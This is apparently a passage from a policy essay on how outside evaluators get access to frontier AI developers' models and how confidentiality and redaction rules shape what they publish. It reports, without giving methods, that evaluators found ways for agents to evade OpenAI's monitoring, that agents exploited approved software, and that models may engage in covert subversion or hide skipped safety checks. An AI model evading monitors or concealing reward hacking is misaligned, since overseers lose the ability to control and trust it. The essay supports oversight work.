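These are expert recommendations, and Hurel and colleagues call for data on how well they work in practice. Even well-funded evaluators are still improving their security. UK AISI's 1 October 2026 update on the security of its own evaluations covered both recent changes and the work still to do.

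### What an enclave cannot protect

An enclave cannot control what people do with material they have already read. Trask and colleagues' diagram of their method shows only overall figures leaving the enclave for the evaluator. In the pilot, however, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them. If any of those answers contained dangerous instructions, protecting them then depended on AVERI's staff and computers. Software could have graded the answers inside the enclave, but nobody could then have checked the grades without reading some of the answers.

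The evaluator also gives up some secrecy when it reports a problem. To repair a safeguard, a developer usually needs the prompts that defeated it, and prompts the developer has seen can no longer serve as held-out tasks. An evaluator with 200 prompts might send 20 and use the other 180 to test whether the repair works more generally. However, holding back more prompts gives the developer less to work with.

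Enclaves are also a poor fit for testing AI agents, because an enclave protects secrets by closing off the ways out, while an agent often needs tools and network connections to do its task. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make these tests safer, because an agent that altered its sandbox would change the measurements and halt the machine. But they describe measuring software as it loads, so a change to a program already running might go unnoticed. An agent that exploits a flaw in approved software, as OpenAI's agents did with Artifactory, may not need to change the software.

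Design details, incident records and users' conversations are useful to an investigator only if somebody reads them. A developer can have people read them in a locked room and can search their bags afterwards, but it can't make an evaluator who later joins a competitor forget a training method.

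## Who decides what evaluators may see and publish?

Because nobody can erase what an evaluator has learned, developers use contracts to control what evaluators read and publish. The hardest disputes concern information that is both a trade secret and evidence of a risk. Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, and that outsiders should also examine how the developer trained it. They would look at intermediate checkpoints, the training tasks and rewards, the example answers, and how staff responded to warning signs, nearly all of which would interest a competitor.

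Suppose a developer rewards a model for finishing programming tasks quickly, and the model learns to skip safety checks and hide that it did. The reward formula explains the behaviour, but it may also be the product of months of experiments. Publishing the formula would let rivals copy it, but without it readers can't tell whether the fault lies in one detail or in the whole training method. In October 2026 Reuters cited a person with knowledge of evaluators' past dealings with developers as saying that this overlap between safety evidence and trade secrets can lead to arguments and redactions.

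### The developers' case

According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at another company while embedded at one.

The worry is reasonable, since few organisations can do this work and METR now has agreements with both companies. But if a ban on simultaneous work applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between them. Requiring separate teams would be better for the public, because METR could still work with both. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, and Apollo Research says it restricts sensitive information to as few people as practical. These are the evaluators' own descriptions, so a developer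 has good reason to check these protections before it grants access.

One argument for controlling what evaluators publish is that they may not recognise a trade secret and could publish it by mistake. That justifies letting the developer read a draft, but not letting it rewrite the conclusions. Fear of staff moving to rivals is a weaker argument, because someone can take a training method to a competitor without a published report.

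In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' sources said both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, though it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It added that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

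A contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The developer's power under such a clause depends on what counts as confidential. OpenAI's published terms count all outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so an evaluator bound by both those terms and such a clause would need consent to quote even one answer from an unreleased model.

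### The evaluators' case

In a September 2026 open letter, evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR also proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

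Their main argument is that a finding only the developer reads may help it repair the model, but customers, legislators and the public also need to see the finding to judge whether the developer is managing the risk.

The letter also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, would fail that test because the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic also pays Accenture for its evaluation work. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

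An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the developer for access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an unequal relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator that publishes a damaging report may not be invited back, and METR and Redwood Research admitted that a related worry had influenced how they wrote up the Hugging Face breach. A developer could reduce this pressure by agreeing to several assessments in advance and giving up the right to cancel them over an unwelcome finding.

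### Three agreements compared

Publication terms have varied between assessments, even for the same evaluator. When METR reported on GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the whole text. METR said this condition applied to no other report on its website. Two months later, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic let METR read the unredacted report and an internal review of it, and interview key employees. METR tried to mark every conclusion that relied on evidence the public could not see.

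The table compares three arrangements for embedded evaluators in 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the first. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and CNA describe the second. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mowshowitz describe the third. A dash marks a term the accounts don't specify.

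| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | One researcher from each, for three weeks | Six researchers | Six researchers, for four months |
| Access | Internal code and documents | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Relevant code, data, training records and checkpoints |
| Exclusions | – | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; items OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
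| Devices | OpenAI's, which never left the premises | Anthropic's laptops | – |
| Contact with staff | Some technical staff; escorts on site | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague in the field | Only staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Redaction | OpenAI may remove sensitive information | Anthropic may require it in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, including evidence |
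| Can the evaluator disclose redactions? | Not independently | Yes, and dispute them | It can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Accounts of Anthropic's agreement differ on how it protects customer data, privileged information and architecture. UA.News lists them as categories that Anthropic may redact, while CNA lists them as things METR can't see at all. If METR can't see them and Anthropic may redact nothing else, redactions should be rare, because METR would have few of these secrets to reveal. If Anthropic may redact other categories, how narrow the redactions are depends on what those categories include.

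Anthropic puts evaluators in three tiers. METR, the only one in the highest tier, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators in the middle tier can too, but they get less information. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. A trial period lets both sides learn how to handle secrets, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to please the company that decides whether to promote it.

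Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't choose its examiner or put part of its business off limits. But examiners' reports are usually confidential, so METR can tell the public more than most examiners can.

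The other three organisations that signed with OpenAI in November are METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit AI research group. Apollo's terms don't necessarily apply to them. OpenAI says assessors' access depends on what each evaluation needs, and may include source code, training data and discussions with its engineers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work.

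### The pilot at OpenAI

During the METR and Redwood pilot, from 21 July to 11 August 2026, the two researchers tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new ways agents might avoid monitoring or security restrictions. OpenAI later told them it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the evaluators explained that they had not designed the pilot to give the public full transparency.

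Keeping the long report private made sense, because a detailed account of how to evade monitoring would help an attacker, and a future model might learn from it too. But it is hard to see what OpenAI gained by preventing the evaluators from disclosing its redactions independently. Disclosing that the company had removed two passages would not help anyone evade the monitoring, and without that disclosure, readers can't tell whether the summary omits the most serious finding. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

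METR had already done a similar exercise at Anthropic. Its *Updates* lists a three-week test of some of the company's internal monitoring and security systems, published in March 2026. METR staff have therefore learned about weaknesses in two rival companies' defences.

### Apollo's rules on evidence and conversations

Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work by OpenAI's models against their developer's intentions: that training gave the models no incentive for it, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will also list the questions it could not assess.

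OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. The rule protects Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence, because if Apollo found that a particular reward had encouraged a model to deceive its monitors, it could publish that finding, but perhaps not the reward or the transcripts that supported the finding.

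Under a stricter rule, Apollo can't publish what it learns from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team noticed a warning sign in June and kept training. Apollo could look for the June records and publish what they show. If it found none, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it couldn't repeat what the engineer had said.

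This is partly reasonable, because an employee may misremember an event or repeat a rumour. But it also gives OpenAI much control over facts that nobody wrote down. Asking for an attestation may also expose the source. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo meets, so a question about one decision in June could narrow the source to two or three people. An evaluator should therefore look for written records first, and ask the employee before seeking confirmation.

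### What can a reader infer when the evidence is missing?

A favourable report is reassuring only if the evaluator could have published an unfavourable one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious problem, and an evaluator would detect the problem 70% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the evaluator can publish freely and reports no problem, the chance that one exists falls to

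(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

If the developer can get half of the bad findings removed without a trace, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 14%. If it can get all of them removed, the chance stays at 20% and the reader learns nothing. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why hiding a conclusion does much more damage than hiding the evidence for it.

When evaluators withhold their evidence, nobody outside can check whether they made a mistake. Publishing details of their method can partly make up for this. If an evaluator reads 1,000 transcripts chosen at random from 50,000 and finds no deception, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, or fewer than 150 of the 50,000. The evaluator can publish this without quoting any of the transcripts. The estimate is unreliable if the developer chose the 1,000 transcripts, so evaluators should always state who selected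 the evidence. It is also unreliable if the evaluator would miss deception when reading it.

If Apollo reports that OpenAI declined to attest to something, readers can't be sure why. The information may have been damaging, since a company would normally be glad to confirm good news, but OpenAI's lawyers might also have refused because the statement would have revealed a training method or because nobody could establish the facts in time.

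### What may employees tell an evaluator?

Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to METR as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, but they may not discuss architecture. An engineer may be unable to explain why a model's reasoning is hard to monitor without describing how the model is built. At OpenAI, an employee who isn't on the authorised list may know about a problem that nobody on the list has seen. These employees could break their confidentiality agreements and lose their jobs if they guess wrongly about what they may share, but if they say nothing, the evaluator may miss the problem.

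The law offers outside evaluators limited protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks when they report a grave danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It does not cover outside evaluators, even those who work in the company's offices.

Developers should give staff written rules before the evaluators arrive. The rules should cover which subjects staff may discuss, whom to ask when they are unsure, and how someone outside the authorised group can reach the evaluator. Developers should also promise in the rules that employees who follow them in good faith won't be punished if the company later decides the information they shared was secret. Managers will need to know whether evaluators will report what individual employees told them,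 since people speak less freely when they expect their boss to find out what they said.

### What law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate the most capable general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can fine a developer that refuses. Everyone involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, with exceptions such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Act does not give the same right of access to other evaluators, such as METR or Apollo.

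Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They also promise evaluators who study a model after its release that they won't train on the test inputs and outputs without permission, or retaliate over published findings if the evaluators follow certain rules. The developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

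California doesn't require outside evaluation, but large developers must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments. Developers may redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These duties don't cover reports that evaluators write.

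Evaluators have also tried to set common terms themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, publishes a standard called AEF-1 with minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. It has no legal force, but if evaluators all ask for the same terms, a developer can less easily pass one over for a more compliant competitor. The White House accord of September 2026 commits developers to independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to conduct it.

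### Would better redaction rules help?

One remedy is to allow redactions only for reasons named in advance, as Anthropic's agreement with METR does. A developer then can't remove a passage just because it is embarrassing. This works better when the reasons are specific. "Intellectual property," the reason OpenAI gave for limiting quotations in the Hugging Face report, is broad enough to cover a model's raw reasoning, while "the number and width of the model's layers" covers much less. When information that the agreement lets a developer redact is also the main evidence of a danger, the developer should have to offer a substitute, such as a paraphrase or a range of figures.

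Disclosing redactions takes less effort and would have improved the OpenAI pilot at almost no risk. The evaluator marks where text is missing, gives the reason and states whether it agrees with the redaction. Sometimes the mark itself reveals too much. For example, labelling a redaction "architecture" in a passage about hidden reasoning would show a competitor where to look. The evaluator could then list the reasons at the end of the report, without linking them to particular passages. Readers still can't tell from these disclosures who is right in a dispute, and an evaluator that fears losing access may not dispute a redaction at all.

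A neutral arbiter could settle such disputes. Judges already do something similar when they privately read a document that one side wants to keep secret. For AI evaluations, the arbiter would need enough technical knowledge to judge whether a passage would help a rival, and no financial tie to either side. The arbiter should read disputed passages on the developer's premises, so that the process doesn't create another copy. Arbitration could be slow, so the evaluator should be free to publish the undisputed material in the meantime. For urgent dangers, the arbiter should have to decide within a few days, even if several more months would produce a better decision.

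Another safeguard is to give regulators an unredacted copy. Developers that sign the EU's safety chapter already agree to give the Commission's AI Office their own unredacted reports on each model, unless national security law requires redactions. A developer has less reason to make self-serving cuts if an official can compare the published version with the full one. But the official needs the time and expertise to do so, and the secrets could also leak from the regulator. In the United States, political pressure is also a danger, given how little the government has published about its own tests.

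An evaluator can't send its full report to a regulator if the contract forbids it, so the contract has to grant that right from the start. In OpenAI's pilot, a regulator with the 61-page report could have compared it with the public summary and asked someone to check that the fixes worked.
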